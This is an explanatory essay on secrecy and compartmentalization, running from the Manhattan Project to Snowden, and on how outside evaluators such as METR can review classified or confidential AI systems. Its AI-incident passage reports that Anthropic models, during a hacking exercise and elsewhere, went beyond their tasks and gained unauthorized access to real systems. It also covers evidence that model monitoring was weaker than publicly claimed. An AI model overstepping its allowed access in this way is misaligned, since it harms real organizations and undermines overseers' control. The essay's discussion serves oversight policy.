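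### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Its head, General Leslie Groves, gave workers only the information their jobs required. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy, describes how the project divided up plant blueprints and spread its orders for raw materials among many suppliers so that few people could see the whole.

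Civilian scientists introduced compartments in 1940, partly to convince the military that professors could keep secrets, though Groves usually gets the credit or blame for the system. The secretary of the scientists' committee later thought they had taken it too far.

The Manhattan Project was kept secret surprisingly well. Few people even at the top of the government knew its purpose before the bombing of Hiroshima. It was harder to hide from physicists. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told the Senate in 1945 that a year earlier every physicist in the country had probably known what his staff were doing. They could guess because so many of their colleagues had moved to one remote place in New Mexico. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the work had become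 secret.

Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with a British team, worked on the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist there, had separately told them about the method, so they could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

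Stricter need-to-know would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed the information he stole. The failure was in vetting, since he was a communist and the Americans had accepted British assurances about him. Compartments may have limited other spies. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, could pass on only rough sketches and descriptions of what he had seen or overheard. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so keeping the spies out might have delayed its bomb by that long.

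### What the secrecy cost

The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate that compartments had delayed the American bomb. He thought American scientists should have realized in fall 1940 that they could separate enough of the right kind of uranium for a weapon, but didn't because no one group had all the information. British scientists, who worked without compartments, reached that conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

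This is one critic's guess about what might have happened, and the delay had other causes. For example, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of the British report. But Szilard's argument doesn't depend on the exact length of the delay, and another episode supports it.

The Navy was developing thermal diffusion, a way to enrich uranium. Groves knew by December 1942 that it had a pilot plant, but his project didn't adopt the method until 1944. The Navy's scientists asked what the project was doing and apparently got no answer. According to Szilard, Oppenheimer learned of the method only because at least two scientists deliberately broke the rules. Oppenheimer's staff then formally requested the information they already had. An Army representative later said the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week.

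Compartmented access may also have hidden a danger at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a plant handled enriched uranium dissolved in water. Too much of the solution in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction. The chemist Harold Urey testified that the staff learned of this danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit.

A former member of the plant's staff disputed this. He said the staff already knew about the risk and had designed the equipment for it, and that later measurements showed the original design was safe. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to inspect the plant, described a much more serious danger in his memoir. The visit was still useful because it led to a larger safety margin, even if it didn't prevent an accident.

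### Information the agencies didn't share before 2001

The strongest official criticism of compartments came from the 9/11 Commission. In January 2000, the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't have the two men put on a watch list until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

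Elizabeth Goitein's 2023 Senate testimony for the Brennan Center (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*) quotes the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that security rules "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation of information among agencies". The commission thought this had made it harder for the government to piece together what different agencies knew.

The record doesn't show that looser classification would have prevented the attacks. CIA officers could have put the men on the watch list under the existing rules, but didn't. When an FBI agent working on a criminal case asked to join the search for al-Mihdhar, colleagues refused because they misunderstood separate rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The case is good evidence that an agency may not recognize which of its secrets another agency needs, but weaker evidence of how much compartments contributed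 to the failure.

The commission wanted agencies to move from a culture of "need-to-know" toward one of "need-to-share". Agencies put more information on shared networks after 2001, including State Department cables on a Secret-level network that the military used. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of those cables and gave them to WikiLeaks.

### Snowden and Teixeira

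Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira took far more classified information than their jobs required. Both maintained computer systems and had Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence.

| | Edward Snowden | Jack Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Job | NSA contractor in Hawaii | Technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard |
| Method | Copied files from the NSA's internal network | Typed out, and later photographed, intelligence reports |
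| Recipients | Journalists | Members of online chat groups |
| When the public found out | June 2013 | April 2023, more than a year after he began |

The House Intelligence Committee estimated that Snowden took 1.5 million documents. He may not have given them all to journalists, who published only a small fraction of what he took. Teixeira took much less, but prosecutors said he had looked at hundreds of classified documents that had nothing to do with his job.

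Tighter access would have helped more in these cases than in Fuchs's. A technician who keeps a server running seldom needs to read what is on it, and encryption can prevent that if someone else holds the keys. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two people to be present when an administrator moved certain data, which makes secret copying harder but slows routine work.

Teixeira's case was also a failure of supervision. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and taking notes. Some of them didn't tell security officials everything they knew. Officials could have stopped him at that point without creating a new compartment.

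### How much information is overclassified?

Many officials think the government classifies too much, but nobody has measured how much. The first three estimates below are from Goitein, and the fourth is from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing record, *Examining the Costs of Overclassification on Transparency and Security* (2017).

| Source | Estimate | Basis | Weakness |
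|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | The amount of classified scientific and technical information could fall by "perhaps as much as 90 percent" | An expert panel's judgment | Excludes most diplomacy and intelligence, and 90 percent is the upper limit |
| Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan | Only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets | Personal judgment | No sample of documents cited |
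| Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, 2004 | 50 percent | Testimony to Congress | No sample of documents cited |
| Representative Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, 2016 | 50 to 90 percent is "not properly labeled" | Unnamed earlier estimates | No source given |

The people who made these estimates had seen many secrets, and some had reason to defend the system, so their agreement that the problem is large is some evidence that it is. But Chaffetz may have been repeating the earlier numbers, so the four estimates can't be treated as independent.

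Estimates of overclassification don't all measure the same thing. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of "Properly Classified" Information* points out that the rules say when an official *may* classify something, so information can be properly classified even if it doesn't need to be. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 Secret documents and finds that ten were classified in violation of the rules. Another 50 meet the damage test, but releasing them would do only slight harm and would benefit the public. The reviewer could honestly report that 10 percent or 60 percent of the documents were overclassified, depending on whether those 50 count.

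A better estimate would need a random sample, outside reviewers who could see the original reasons for each decision, and a definition agreed in advance. ISOO's document checks can't provide this estimate because they count faulty markings.

Some individual cases are easier to judge. The Navy kept a World War II report on shark attacks classified until 1958, although newspapers had already covered many of the attacks. In a much more serious case, an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff in a 1947 memo to classify documents on human radiation experiments if the documents might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The purpose was to hide wrongdoing, and the current executive order forbids classifying information for that reason.

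Officials have a strong incentive to classify when in doubt. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, told the House committee that many people had rightly faced penalties for mishandling secrets, but that he knew of no one who had been punished for classifying something improperly. Goitein adds that overclassification makes leaks more likely, because more employees need clearances to do ordinary work and officials lose respect for markings that often seem pointless.

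Restricting access can also leave nobody who knows about every program. James Clapper, the former director of national intelligence, said that only God could see all special access programs. In 2011 the Pentagon's list of their code names was 300 pages long.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how long a general AI capability will stay secret. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, even with excellent spies, partly because it had to find uranium and build huge plants. AI developers already have chips and can reach similar results on their own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in cryptography. Chinese models may be only about three months behind.

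If a rival will soon make the same discovery, secrecy can provide only a short delay. That delay could still be valuable if organizations use it to repair their systems, but much less so if the engineers who would make the repairs aren't allowed to know what is wrong.

Secrets about a particular system can last longer than secrets about general advances. China could build a better model without learning that LARKSPUR, the fictional drone software, misses trucks under striped netting. An enemy would need to test LARKSPUR, steal a report or get lucky. A compartment is therefore easier to justify for that weakness than for a general advance in image recognition.

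Model weights resemble the files Snowden took more than the knowledge Fuchs had. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A thief can copy the weights without understanding them, although using them requires suitable chips. But hardly anyone needs a copy, since people can use a model through a server without handling the file. A company can therefore limit access to the file to very few people with little disruption to its ordinary work.

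People outside the original team often find a system's faults. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This shows that an outside test can expose conduct serious enough for the developer to investigate. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such behavior, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and the model was running without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases.

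Even preparing for an outside review can help uncover errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of roughly 141,000 records that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI risks, Anthropic's staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

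Anthropic had missed the fourth case while checking its own work. METR didn't discover it, and Anthropic might have found it eventually, but a classified program with no outside reviewer would have one fewer occasion to recheck its work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work in late 2026 is unusually direct evidence that access can change an expert's judgment. In these reviews, Anthropic decided what to withhold under company confidentiality, not government classification, and no official had assessed whether disclosure would damage national security.

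In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

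They still agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. Access changed their view of a safeguard but not their overall conclusion. This could become important if later models are more capable and safety depends more on the monitoring. Outsiders can't check whether the researchers interpreted the examples correctly, because the examples are still private.

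A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached a similar conclusion using a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The public saw much less of the evidence. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and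 couldn't discuss.

This arrangement lets readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. METR had done something similar in March, when it read an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

The terms of access vary a good deal. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though it made no redactions. That same month, it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, without keeping a veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

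SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's access to Anthropic isn't real oversight, because Anthropic can revoke it and METR has few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak in one respect, since a bank can't remove its supervisors. But METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that an evaluator without legal power can still tell the public something the company didn't.

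### Cleared evaluators who publish unclassified conclusions

The government could use a similar arrangement for classified AI. Independent experts would get clearances and read-ins, examine a system and its test records, and publish their conclusion without the secret details. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a limited version of this, in which secure research centers would check the NSA's hacking benchmark.

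Outside review of classified work, with an unclassified summary, has worked in another field, nuclear weapons. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government on classified problems since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed studies of how the plutonium in nuclear warheads ages. The full report was classified, but an unclassified summary said that the plutonium in most warhead types would last at least 100 years. Members of Congress without access to warhead designs could use that number when deciding whether to pay for replacements.

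An evaluator of LARKSPUR might publish the sentence "The software isn't reliable enough to choose targets without a second source." This would warn Congress and the public without mentioning netting. The Air Force might object that an enemy who read it would know to look for a weakness, and if the sentence fell under the classification guide, the evaluator couldn't publish it.

The Air Force and the evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing before the test on the possible conclusions, such as "ready", "not ready" and "not enough evidence". The Air Force could then decide whether publishing any of them would cause harm before it knew whether the result would embarrass it. It would also have to let the evaluators disclose any later decision to block publication. METR negotiated a similar right with a company, but a cleared evaluator would need the agency's consent or a new law.

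Even that wouldn't work for SORREL, the fictional Army targeting system, because an evaluator couldn't publicly admit that a waived program exists. The most she could publish might be a yearly total, such as "we examined nine programs and found that two had reported misleading error rates". Readers would learn that a problem existed but not where, and the defense committees' leaders would have to find out.

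The evaluators would also add to the risk of a leak. Six people who inspected 20 programs would know the worst weaknesses of all 20, which would make them valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service. Assigning different evaluators to different programs would limit the damage one spy could do, but the evaluators would be less likely to notice that two programs had the same fault.

Clearance rules would exclude foreign experts and delay many Americans, perhaps until the model was out of date. The government would need to clear a team in advance, as in LawAI's proposed reserve corps, and give it steady work.

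The evaluators' independence may be the hardest condition to meet. An agency that dislikes a report can decline to renew the contract or decide that the evaluators no longer need access, and courts are reluctant to review decisions about clearances. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, which survived because the agency responsible for nuclear warheads took over as its sponsor. Congress could better protect AI evaluators by giving them separate, multi-year funding and requiring agencies to tell the defense or intelligence committees whenever they refuse evaluators access.
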